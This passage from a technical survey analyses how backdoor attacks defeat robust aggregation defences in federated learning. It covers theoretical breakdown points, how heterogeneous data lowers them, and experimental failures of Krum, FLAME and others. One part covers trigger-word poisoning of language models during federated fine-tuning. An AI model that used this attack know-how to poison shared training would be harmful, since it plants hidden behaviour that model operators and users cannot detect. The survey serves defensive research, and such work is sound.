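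Suppose every weight has the same small influence on the backdoor, with some strengthening it when raised and others when lowered. Chance errors then largely cancel out, and their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of weights. The attackers choose the helpful direction for each weight, so their shifts add up in full. In a network with 1.7 million weights, such as the small digit-recognition model described earlier, the combined effect of a 0.14 shift is about 1,800 times the typical combined effect of the chance errors. The true ratio could be far from this, because real weights differ in importance and their errors are related. The calculation also assumes the attackers know roughly what the honest clients will send.

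*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) concludes that if the only assumption is a limit on how much honest updates vary, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean exceeds the best achievable error by a factor of the square root of the number of weights. For 1.7 million weights, that factor is about 1,300.

By the same arithmetic, a single attacker can beat Krum. If honest updates vary independently in every weight, the squared distance between two of them averages twice the variance per weight. If an attacker's update is 0.9 standard deviations from the honest mean in every weight, its squared distance from an honest update averages only 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 times the variance per weight. The attacker's update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so it gets the lowest score.

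Better rules can reduce such errors but can't eliminate them. Yin and colleagues proved that every rule's worst-case error is at least proportional to the malicious share. Their upper limit on the median's error also includes a factor that grows as the malicious share approaches one half. Even with unlimited clients and data, this factor is about 4 at a malicious share of one third, about 10 at 45 percent and about 38 at 49 percent.

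The theorem for the median also requires far more clients than the model has weights, so it provides no guarantee for 100 clients training a network with 1.7 million weights. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of weights.

### What theory now proves about Multi-Krum

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum calculates the same scores but averages the $k$ lowest-scoring updates, and practitioners usually prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version, in which the server picks one update, removes it from the list and starts again, but left a proof for the simpler version as an open problem. Fung and colleagues put Multi-Krum's theoretical limit at 33 percent malicious clients.

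Bareilles and colleagues published the first proof for the simpler version in 2026. It covers any malicious share below one half, provided the server averages no more than $n - m$ updates. They measure robustness by dividing the distance between the rule's result and the honest average by the spread of the honest updates around that average. Their robustness coefficient is the largest value the square of this ratio can take, whatever the clients send. A low coefficient limits how far attackers can move the model in a round, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, which may need only a small movement in the right direction.

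For any rule, the coefficient is at least $m/(n - 2m)$. An extension of the symmetry argument shows why. Suppose seven of ten clients send 0 and three send 1. If the three are malicious, a robust rule has to return 0 because all seven honest clients sent 0. But if three of the clients who sent 0 are malicious instead, the honest clients are four who sent 0 and three who sent 1. Their average is 0.43, but the rule still returns 0 because it receives the same values.

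The next table gives the worst-case error for 100 clients and a server that averages $n - m$ updates, using the formulas in Bareilles and colleagues' paper. The error is expressed as a multiple of the honest spread, and that multiple is the square root of the coefficient.

| Malicious share | Any rule: at least | Multi-Krum: at least | Multi-Krum: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
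| 20% | 0.58 | 1.15 | 2.11 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 1.73 | 2.79 |
| 40% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4.15 |

The lower limit for Multi-Krum drops at 40 percent only because the stricter proof requires fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious. Once a third or more are malicious, only the general limit for all rules applies. These errors are larger than the median shifts calculated above because they cover any pattern of honest updates, not just a normal distribution.

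Krum's worst-case error at 10 percent lies between 1.09 and 2.56. Multi-Krum's upper limit is never higher than Krum's, and it is lower if the server averages at least 39 of the 100 updates. But the two ranges overlap, so the theorem doesn't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, although experiments suggest it is.

In the example behind Multi-Krum's lower limit, honest clients send different updates. Of 100 clients, 80 honest ones send 0, ten honest ones send −1 and ten attackers send slightly less than +1. The server averages the 90 updates with the lowest scores. The attackers' updates are slightly closer to 0 than the honest updates at −1 are, so the server keeps all ten attackers and discards the ten honest clients that sent −1. The result is +0.11, while the honest average is −0.11.

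## At what share do defences fail in experiments?

In experiments with fixed attacks, defences fail at malicious shares ranging from 10 percent to more than 50 percent. The same defence can fail at either end of this range. FLAME removed backdoors at shares just below 50 percent in its developers' tests, but in *BackFed*, a simple backdoor worked 84 percent of the time against FLAME with 10 percent of clients malicious. Much of the variation therefore comes from differences between the tests, and the share at which a defence fails means little without the details of the attack.

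### Defences that hold until about half the clients are malicious

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five older defences with up to 90 percent malicious clients. The server chose 30 of 100 clients per round, and the share of malicious clients in each round matched their share among all clients. In the main attack, malicious clients added a small white mark to 30 percent of their training images and gave them the attacker's label.

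The five defences were Krum, FLAME, norm clipping, RSA and FLTrust. RSA limits each client's influence by using only the sign of its change to each weight. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small set of trusted data and compares the clients' updates with its own.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the defences gave satisfactory results when fewer than 40 percent of clients were malicious. FLAME did best in that range and became gradually less effective above it. On CIFAR-10, all of the defences worked below 50 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photos in 100 classes, FLAME and Krum worked below 40 percent. Above these shares, only FLTrust and the paper's own defence, which combines part of each client's model, still worked on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

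With 90 percent of clients malicious, the attack on MNIST succeeded every time under Krum, FLAME and norm clipping. Under FLTrust it succeeded 10 percent of the time, the same rate a model with no backdoor would show.

Krum worked on MNIST with 60 percent malicious clients and became ineffective only at 80 percent. A defence can succeed beyond the limit of its guarantee if the attacker doesn't take advantage of the missing guarantee. These attackers trained on very different data and didn't try to send the similar updates that mislead Krum. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute the result to starting from a pre-trained model.

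Edge-case backdoors were harder to stop. FLAME worked when fewer than 40 percent of clients were malicious, but at 90 percent the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time even against FLTrust, about as often as against plain averaging. It is unclear what the test images showed, because Zhang and colleagues describe them as aircraft pointing southwest, whereas the attack they cite uses Southwest Airlines planes.

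Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, found a similar limit for language models. They had ten clients jointly fine-tune the open models Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions. All the clients were honest, but some unknowingly held poisoned examples that paired a word such as "Firstly" in the question with an answer the attacker chose. The relevant share is therefore that of clients with poisoned data.

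Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses the frequency components of updates, kept attack success close to zero while fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. Both failed when more than half did. A third defence, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median. Attack success rose under FoundationFL even when fewer than half the clients held poisoned data.

Plain averaging, which has no defence against backdoors, also withstood a small number of affected clients in this test. When a tenth of each affected client's examples were poisoned, attack success was below 1 percent with one affected client in ten and above 60 percent with four in ten. The affected clients followed the protocol and did not strengthen their updates.

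### Defences that fail between 20 and 40 percent

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, tested a backdoor in a federation of 20 clients, using a mark resembling an equals sign as the trigger. They compared the usual robust rules with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and with their own rule, which weights each client's update according to the estimated probability that the client is honest.

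The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, in percent. In the last column, up to nine of the 20 clients were malicious, but they behaved honestly in some rounds.

| Rule | 20% malicious | 40% malicious | Up to 45%, attacking on and off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 98 | 100 | 97 |
| Median | 47 | 100 | 97 |
| Geometric median | 15 | 96 | 30 |
| Multi-Krum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
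| Bayesian rule | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Accuracy on clean images was 91 or 92 percent in every case, so the model's ordinary performance would not have revealed the backdoor. The trimmed mean failed with 20 percent malicious clients, although the server trimmed exactly the right share from each end. Twenty percent is within the rule's theoretical limit, but staying within that limit doesn't rule out a backdoor.

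The geometric median did much better in the last column than at a constant 40 percent, because the larger group of attackers attacked only some of the time. A higher malicious share therefore doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

On MNIST, all the robust rules kept attack success at or below 1 percent when 20 percent of clients were malicious. At 40 percent, attack success under the median was still only 3 percent, but accuracy on clean digits had fallen to 41 percent, which made the model barely usable.

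Multi-Krum's results depend partly on information that a real server would lack. In each column, the server kept exactly as many updates as there were honest clients (16, 12 and 11). In a further test, Karakulev and colleagues had the server keep 12 updates while they varied the malicious share from 10 to 40 percent. Multi-Krum still suppressed the backdoor, so overestimating the number of attackers did not weaken the protection. None of these tests covers a server that underestimates that number.

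Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, studied networks without a server, where each client exchanges models with its neighbours and combines them itself. They raised the malicious share from 15 to 50 percent on three fairly easy tasks, using a short attack. The defences that did well at 15 to 25 percent were FLAME, Multi-Krum and their own ABALANCE. In ABALANCE, a client accepts a neighbour's model only if it is within a certain distance of the client's own. This limit adapts to the models the client receives and tightens over time.

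On a task that identifies physical activities from smartphone sensors, all three defences still limited attack success to 20 percent at the end of training when 40 percent of clients were malicious. On German traffic signs, the defences became much less effective when more than 33 percent of clients were malicious.

### Defences that fail at 10 or 15 percent

Other tests broke several of the same defences at much lower shares. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and chose ten at random per round. They ran three attacks on CIFAR-10:

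- BadNets adds the same mark to every poisoned image.
- LP plants the backdoor in the few layers of the network that matter most to it.
- A3FL adjusts the mark to the current global model, which makes the backdoor easier to learn.

On the ResNet-18 network, BadNets had an average success rate of 98 percent under plain averaging, 93 percent under FLAME, 89 percent under FLTrust and 56 percent under Multi-Krum. Krum reduced it to 1 percent, but accuracy on clean images was only 44 percent, about half its level under plain averaging, and LP still succeeded 94 percent of the time. On a second network, VGG-19, Krum worked better against LP, which succeeded 2 percent of the time, than against BadNets, which succeeded 49 percent of the time. FLIP, a defence in which clients reconstruct possible triggers and train the model to resist them, kept BadNets below 5 percent and LP below 9 percent on both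 networks but had no effect on A3FL.

When Yan and colleagues then raised the malicious share from 10 to 40 percent, most defences performed much worse. Their own defence, FedBAP, in which clients also train against imitation triggers, kept attack success below 3 percent for BadNets and below 6 percent for LP and A3FL. However, the team increased FedBAP's training strength from 1 to 1.5 for LP and to 3 for A3FL. With 40 percent malicious clients, the A3FL backdoor returned at settings below 3, and accuracy fell noticeably at 4. A real operator would have to find the right setting without knowing which attack to expect.

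Some of the paper's figures should also be read with caution. For FLTrust against BadNets on CIFAR-100, Yan and colleagues report an average success rate of 64 percent over the last 20 rounds and a highest rate of 48 percent over the same rounds. An average can't be higher than the highest value, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The benchmark *BackFed* tested many defences under the same conditions, with 10 percent malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the server again chose ten of 100 clients at random, and the attack ran for 300 rounds on a model that had already finished ordinary training. When the backdoor's trigger was a fixed mark, several defences did worse than plain averaging. The attack's success rate was 58 percent under plain averaging, 83 percent under the trimmed mean, 84 percent under FLAME and 87 percent under FoolsGold, but 5 percent under Krum.

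FLAME's filter discarded only 11.5 percent of the malicious updates, and about 96 percent of the updates it discarded were honest. Filtering therefore raised the malicious share of the remaining updates, as in the earlier FLAME experiment.

A more advanced attack, IBA, trains a separate network to generate the trigger. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100 percent under every defence in *BackFed* except RLR, where it was 61 percent. RLR adjusts the size and direction of each change to the model according to how far clients agree on its sign.

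Bouchiha and colleagues used 15 percent malicious clients in their main comparison of 13 defences. They tested the defences against IBA, A3FL and Neurotoxin, which makes a backdoor last longer by placing it in weights that honest clients rarely change. They ran each attack on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with either similar or heterogeneous data across clients, which gave 52 combinations of defence and data per attack. They counted a defence as failed if the backdoor worked at least half the time on any honest client's model.

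By this standard, defences failed in 75 percent of the combinations under IBA, 35 percent under A3FL and 21 percent under Neurotoxin. IBA defeated all 13 defences on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, when clients had similar data, six defences kept its success rate at 10 percent or less.

The 15 percent figure understates the share of attackers that some clients faced. Three of the network's 20 clients were malicious, and each client had ten neighbours. If the links are random, about one honest client in eight has all three attackers among its neighbours, a local share of 30 percent. The score comes from the worst-affected honest client, so clients in that position may determine it.

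### The results side by side

Only Bouchiha and colleagues set a numerical threshold between success and failure, and only in their main comparison. For the other results, the table gives the attack success rate or the change that accompanied the failure.

| Source | Defence | Attack and data | Share at which it fails | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | FLAME | White mark; MNIST and CIFAR-100 | Above 40% | No set line; attack success rises |
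| Zhang and colleagues | Krum | White mark; MNIST | By 80%; works at 60% | No set line; attack success rises |
| Zhao and colleagues | Krum, FreqFed | Trigger words; factual questions | Above 50% | No set line; attack success rises from near zero |
| Karakulev and colleagues | Trimmed mean | Equals-sign mark; CIFAR-10 | By 20% | No set line; 98% success |
| Karakulev and colleagues | Geometric median | Equals-sign mark; CIFAR-10 | Between 20% and 40% | No set line; success rises from 15% to 96% |
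| Karakulev and colleagues | Multi-Krum | Equals-sign mark; CIFAR-10 | No failure up to 45% | No set line; success stays at 8% |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | FLAME, Multi-Krum, ABALANCE | Brief A3FL attack; traffic signs, no server | Above 33% | No set line; sharp deterioration |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | All 13 tested | IBA; CIFAR-10, no server | At 15% | At least 50% success on any honest client's model |
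| Yan and colleagues | FLAME | BadNets; CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | At 10%, the lowest share tested | No set line; 93% success |
| *BackFed* | Trimmed mean, FLAME | Fixed mark; CIFAR-10 | At 10% | No set line; 83% and 84% success |

### Why the results differ so much

One cause is the strength of the attack, which can be measured by its success against plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues' BadNets attack succeeded 98 percent of the time on ResNet-18 with 10 percent malicious clients, while Zhang and colleagues' attack reached only 35 percent with 90 percent malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues' finding that every defence held below 50 percent on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence for those defences, since the attack did poorly even without one. The two experiments used different networks and client training times, but neither paper isolates the reason for the gap.

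The timing of the attack can reverse the ranking of defences. Some attackers send greatly enlarged updates in a single round, while others send inconspicuous ones over many rounds. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* that earlier defences focused on single-round attacks and overlooked many-round ones. *BackFed* tested both types with a fixed mark on CIFAR-10 and 10 percent malicious clients. The table gives attack success in percent.

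| Defence | Small updates over 300 rounds | Enlarged updates in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58 | 99 |
| Trimmed mean | 83 | 1 |
| Norm clipping | 49 | 0 |
| Krum | 5 | 76 |

Enlarged updates are easy to trim or clip, but Krum wrongly selects them because they lie close to one another. A paper that tested only one kind of attack could recommend Krum or dismiss it, depending on the attack.

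Attack duration also matters within *BackDFL*. In the main comparison, the A3FL attack on traffic signs ran for about 30 rounds. With heterogeneous data, it reached 85 percent success against Multi-Krum at a malicious share of 15 percent. In the test with a rising share, Multi-Krum held up until the malicious share reached about 33 percent, but the attack was shorter and *BackDFL* reported its success rate at the end of training instead of at its peak.

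Removing the server can also weaken a defence. Bouchiha and colleagues ran Neurotoxin on the activity-recognition task with 15 percent malicious clients, with and without a server. One filter, SPP, limited attack success to about 20 percent with a server, but without one the attack succeeded almost every time. Without a server, each client sees only its neighbours' models and compares them with its own, which gradually picks up the backdoor.

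Triggers that attackers optimise against the model work partly by exploiting weaknesses it already has. *BackFed* found that such triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60 percent of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates. A defence could therefore fail by Bouchiha and colleagues' 50 percent standard even if it had kept out every malicious update. This may partly explain IBA's success on CIFAR-10, and why IBA succeeded every time in *BackFed* against a version of Multi-Krum that knew the number of attackers in each round and removed 82 percent of their updates.

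Coding errors affect some published results. According to *BackFed*, most attack programs add the trigger after converting an image to the numerical scale the network uses, although a real attacker would have to change the image itself. The official code for A3FL also allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker when *BackFed* corrected this.

Chance also affects these results. With 20 clients, a trimmed mean that drops nine values from each end leaves only the middle two, and their average is the median. The two rules should then perform alike, unless the software calculates the median differently. Yet in Karakulev and colleagues' test with up to 45 percent malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, attack success was 46 percent under the median and 59 percent under the trimmed mean. Smaller differences between defences in such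 tables may be due to chance.

### Whether any of this supports a ten percent limit

These experiments don't show that defences generally fail above 10 percent. *BackFed* and Yan and colleagues use 10 percent malicious clients as their standard setting, so a failure there doesn't show at what lower share the defence would have worked. Some defences also didn't fail at that share. On CIFAR-10, Krum limited a simple trigger's success rate to 5 percent in *BackFed* and to 1 percent on one of Yan and colleagues' two networks, and Multi-Krum withstood a different trigger with up to 45 percent malicious clients in Karakulev and colleagues' experiment.

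Bouchiha and colleagues write in their summary that defences fail at malicious shares "as low as 15%". This was their default setting and the lowest share in the test where they increased the number of attackers, so the result doesn't show the share at which defences start to fail.

Zhao and colleagues report attack success above 85 percent when they poisoned less than 10 percent of the training examples and spread the poisoned examples across the clients. When they confined the poisoned data to one client in ten, the backdoor almost never worked.

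To establish a general limit of ten percent, researchers would have to show that defences work below it and fail above it across different attacks and datasets. It is doubtful that defences work consistently even below ten percent. In the main comparison in *BackDFL*, the malicious share was always 15 percent, but attack success ranged from 4 to 94 percent depending on the defence, the attack and the data.

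## Why do differences between honest clients lower the limit?

When honest clients hold different data, their updates spread out, and an attacker can do damage with an update that lies well inside the spread.

Suppose eight honest clients each send one number. Four send −1 and four send +1, so the honest average is 0. Two attackers also send +1, so the server receives six values of +1 and four of −1. The median is now +1, and Krum also selects +1. Only 20 percent of the clients are malicious, and they sent the same value as half of the honest clients. The plain average is 0.2, which is much closer to the honest average.

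Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, call this the mimic attack. They tested it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. A separate test used 20 honest clients, no attackers, and a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
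|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Krum | 98 | 90 | 90 | 37 |
| Median | 98 | 80 | 91 | 64 |
| Geometric median | 99 | 83 | 93 | 79 |

The second column shows that robust rules can fail even without an attacker. If every client has different data, no single update represents them all, and a rule that looks for a typical update ignores clients with unusual data. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models in that column had learned only the two or three most common digits.

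### Measuring how much honest clients disagree

Calculating how far heterogeneity lowers the limit requires a measure of heterogeneity. The theory assumes that each client sends a gradient, which shows how the client's loss (the model's error on that client's data) changes as each weight changes. The simplest update is a small step against the gradient.

Older theory assumed that honest gradients stay within a fixed average distance $G$ of their mean. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this assumption fails even when fitting a straight line. Their example has two clients fitting the one-weight model $y = θx$. The first client has the data point $x = 1$, $y = 0$, and its gradient is θ. The second has $x = 0$, $y = 1$. Its prediction is 0 whatever θ is, so its gradient is always 0. The mean gradient is θ/2, and each client's gradient is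 θ/2 away from it, a distance that grows without limit as θ grows.

Allouah and colleagues therefore use a condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the disagreement grow with the mean gradient. If $g_i$ is the gradient of honest client $i$ and $\bar g$ is the mean of the $n - m$ honest gradients, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$$

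for every possible setting of the model's weights. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains when the model is as good as it can be for the honest clients as a group, since $\bar g$ is then zero. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. The two clients above satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

### The breakdown point 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues proved that no training method can guarantee a bounded error for every problem that meets this condition unless

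$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

When $B$ is zero, the limit is the familiar 50 percent. It falls to 33 percent when $B^2 = 1$, 20 percent when $B^2 = 3$, and 10 percent when $B^2 = 8$.

The proof, like the argument for the one-half limit, uses two scenarios that the server can't tell apart. In a simplified version, the server has to choose one number for ten clients. Two clients have the lowest loss at 0, two have it at 1,000, and the loss of the other six barely depends on the number. If the two clients at 0 are malicious, the right answer is 1,000, and if the two at 1,000 are malicious, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so whatever number it chooses is wrong by at least 500 in one of them. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make this error as large as one likes.

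The six indifferent clients don't help, because their gradients are close to zero. In either scenario, two of the eight honest clients send a gradient $g$ and six send about 0. The mean is $g/4$, and the average squared distance from the mean is $3g^2/16$, which is three times the square of the mean. This corresponds to $B^2 = 3$ and a limit of 20 percent. Two attackers among ten clients are exactly at that limit. In the full proof, the six clients have a slight preference for 0. Once the malicious share reaches the breakdown point, that preference can be arbitrarily weak without violating the condition, and the two right answers can be arbitrarily far apart.

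In this example, $B^2$ grows as fewer honest clients hold the relevant information. If $k$ of $h$ honest clients send the same gradient and the rest send zero, $B^2$ is $h/k - 1$, and $k$ attackers reach the limit. The attackers have to match only the number of honest clients with information about the point in dispute. The two fake clients in the digit experiment described earlier succeeded for a similar reason.

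### Error grows before the limit

Heterogeneity also increases the error that attackers can cause below the breakdown point. For losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, Allouah and colleagues proved that the worst-case error is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{n-(2+B^2)\,m}$$

The error here is how far the honest clients' average loss is above its minimum, and μ is the bowl's curvature where it is flattest. The second fraction contains the effect of the attackers. The table gives this fraction's value, calculated from the formula.

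| B² | Breakdown point | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 15% malicious | 19% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.80 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.10 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

For $B^2 = 3$, the factor triples as the share of malicious clients rises from 5 to 10 percent, and triples again from 10 to 15 percent. The model may therefore already be much worse when the share is at three quarters of the limit.

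Longer training doesn't remove this error. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, used the older condition, in which $B$ is zero, and split the total error into a part that shrinks as training continues and a part that remains when clients hold different data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs an example with two honest clients and an aggregation rule that meets the formal definition of robustness, but training with that rule minimises a different function from the honest clients' objective. Adding momentum, which averages each client's gradients over time, doesn't prevent this.

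### Experiments on the lower limit

Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each of which held images of only one digit. They added between one and nine attackers who sent reversed gradients. The server first applied a step that makes the updates more alike, then aggregated them using Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median. All four rules failed once more than about a quarter of the clients were malicious. The reported failure point is just above one quarter in the main text and just below it in an appendix. The experiment tested no share between 23 percent (three attackers) and 29 percent (four attackers), so it cannot show which is right.

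A breakdown at one quarter would correspond to $B^2 = 2$, but Allouah and colleagues didn't predict the breakdown point from a measured $B$. The experiment shows that the limit can fall well below one half, but it doesn't test the exact formula.

Extreme heterogeneity doesn't always cause failure. In another of their experiments, three of the ten clients were malicious and the seven honest ones held a single data point each. The model still converged under four different attacks, though more slowly than without attackers.

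A later experiment, in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), varied heterogeneity and kept the malicious share fixed at six of 20 clients. The researchers trained a digit classifier, sorting part of the data by digit before dividing it among the clients and distributing the rest at random. With half the data sorted, the median kept 87 percent accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks. Its accuracy fell to 53 percent with 60 percent sorted, and to 9 percent, no better than guessing, with 70 percent sorted.

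### Why staying below the limit does not rule out a backdoor

The theorem concerns the model's error on the honest clients' data, which may contain no examples of the backdoor. A model with a backdoor can give the same answers on all of this data as a model without one, and so have the same loss. Even a guarantee of zero error on honest data therefore could not rule out a backdoor. A backdoor is harder to add without raising the loss on honest data when a simple model has only one best setting of its weights, but a neural network usually has many settings that fit the honest data about equally well.

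A semantic backdoor does affect some honest data, but the effect on overall accuracy can be tiny. If one honest image in 10,000 shows the feature that triggers the backdoor, getting every such image wrong lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors that exploit heterogeneous data as a challenging open problem, and say their own work focuses on overall accuracy, "not on any subproblem".

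The theorem is also hard to apply because operators seldom know $B$. The condition has to hold for every setting of the weights, so measuring $B$ exactly would mean checking all of them. Allouah and colleagues instead estimated $G$ and $B$ from 101 points on a straight line between a trained model and a very distant one. They considered only values of $B$ for which the number of attackers was within the theoretical limit, so this estimate can't be used to predict when a system will break down. The estimate also requires the honest clients' gradients, and an operator whose system is under attack doesn't know which clients are honest.

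Theory can cap $B$, but the cap is often too loose to be useful. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) shows that $B^2$ is at most $2(L/\mu - 1)$ for bowl-shaped losses, where $L/\mu$ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. If that ratio is 100, $B^2$ could be as high as 198, so the breakdown point could be anywhere between 0.5 and 50 percent. The cap doesn't apply to neural networks, because their losses aren't bowl-shaped.

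### Backdoor defences on heterogeneous data

Little about backdoors follows from the theorem, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences in *Breaking the Illusion* that try to identify malicious clients before the server combines the updates. In their standard set-up, 30 of 100 clients were malicious and the server chose 25 clients per round. The attackers poisoned 20 percent of their data with DBA, an attack that divides one trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part. Ye and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the backdoor worked less than 20 percent of the time and main-task accuracy fell by no more than 3 percent.

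In some tests, each client held only two or three classes. In others, a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5 or α = 0.1 determined how each class was divided among the clients. Further tests varied the amount of noise added to clients' images or the amount of data each client held.

FLAME, FreqFed, FLDetector and FLShield did comparatively well on CIFAR-10. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and flags clients that deviate. FLShield has other clients test the submitted models on their own data. All four defences withstood most of the milder settings but failed at α = 0.1, where the backdoor worked 92 percent of the time under FLAME, 93 percent under FreqFed, 96 percent under FLDetector and more than 93 percent under FLShield.

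FLTrust typically caught only 45 to 55 percent of the malicious clients. If the server's trusted data differs from an honest client's data, that client's update also looks suspicious. FoolsGold failed whenever clients held different mixtures of classes, because the attackers' data then differed too and their updates were no longer similar enough for it to detect.

Differences in classes between clients did the most harm, while noise in the images had almost no effect. Task difficulty also mattered. Most defences worked on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, but nearly all failed on CINIC-10, a larger and more varied set of photos with the same number of classes as CIFAR-10. FLShield failed on CINIC-10 even when all clients had similar data.

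Ye and colleagues also found that attackers were harder to catch when they poisoned less of their data or made fewer passes over it. Their updates then stay within the spread of the honest ones. When each client held data from two classes, FoolsGold failed against attackers who poisoned 20 percent of their data but succeeded against those who poisoned 40 or 50 percent. In the same setting, FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass over their data per round but succeeded when they made three or more.

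In the most extreme test, each honest client held a single class, and the attackers used edge-case images with a false label. An honest client with only frogs labels everything "frog", so it looks the same as an attacker who labels unusual images "frog". FLDetector and FLShield rated the attackers as more trustworthy than honest clients, because the global model had learned more from the attackers' consistent updates than from the honest clients' conflicting ones. Only FoolsGold succeeded, because the attackers all used similar images. Ye and colleagues note that attackers could evade FoolsGold by adding random noise to their updates.

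They conclude that every such defence fails beyond some level of heterogeneity. For FLAME on CIFAR-10, that level was around α = 0.4. But they kept the malicious share at 30 percent, so the study does not show how the tolerable share changes with heterogeneity. A defence that fails at α = 0.1 with 30 attackers might still work with five. They also didn't estimate $B$, so their results can't be compared with the theoretical limit.

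### Making honest updates more alike

One remedy is to reduce the spread of the updates before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a rule such as the median to the averages. In the example at the start of this section, with six values of +1 and four of −1, the server could form five pairs. The median of the pair averages is 0, the correct answer, in 20 of every 21 possible pairings, and still +1 in the rest.

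Bucketing reduces the variance of honest updates by a factor of $s$, but it can multiply the malicious share by the same factor, because one extreme update spoils its whole group of $s$. If ten clients are grouped in pairs, two attackers can spoil two of the five groups. Three attackers can spoil three, leaving the median without an honest majority.

*Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing for depending on a lucky shuffle and proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - m$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the same example, the server averages each +1 with the other five +1s and two −1s, which gives 0.5, and each −1 becomes 0. The median falls from 1 to 0.5, and the result is the same every time. *ProDiGy* (2025) notes that mixing takes more computation than bucketing but improves robustness more.

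Wang, Sheng and colleagues compared the two methods on digits with half the data sorted. Without either method, the usual rules tolerated at least six attackers among 20 clients. With bucketing, the rules failed with more than four attackers, while with mixing, accuracy stayed high even with nine. With six attackers, mixing helped when up to 60 percent of the data was sorted, but the rules failed when more than 80 percent was. As honest clients become less alike, an honest update's nearest neighbours are more likely to include malicious ones, and mixing then spreads the attackers' influence.

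The rule proposed by Wang, Sheng and colleagues discards any update beyond a certain distance from the current estimate of the average. With six attackers and 70 percent of the data sorted, it kept 92 percent accuracy under the worst of six attacks. Some of these attacks used very large updates, which are easy for this rule to discard. Against a subtler attack with half the data sorted, it reached 93 percent, slightly less than the 95 percent of a rule that shortens distant updates instead of discarding them. None of the six attacks planted a backdoor. Wang, Sheng and colleagues also state a breakdown point of one half for their rule, but this doesn't contradict the lower limit because they assume that $B$ is zero.

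These remedies are proven to work only for smaller malicious shares than the experiments might suggest. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) restates the main result for mixing, which is that combining it with the trimmed mean or the geometric median brings the aggregation error within a constant factor of the best possible. That constant lowers the largest malicious share at which training provably works. Gaucher and colleagues' rule, which is related to norm clipping, is an example. By their formulas, if $B^2 = 3$, the error is provably bounded only when fewer than about 11 percent of clients are malicious, and provably close to the best possible only below 5 percent, while the theoretical limit for the same $B$ is 20 percent.

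Another approach, proposed in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), has clients weight the classes in their data so that they all train towards the same mixture of classes. The differences between honest gradients then tend to zero as the amount of data grows. But weighting can't make up for a class that a client has no examples of. Malicious clients can also distort the common mixture, and they shift it furthest by putting all their weight on the class that honest clients weight least.

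## How do random selection and repeated rounds help the attacker?

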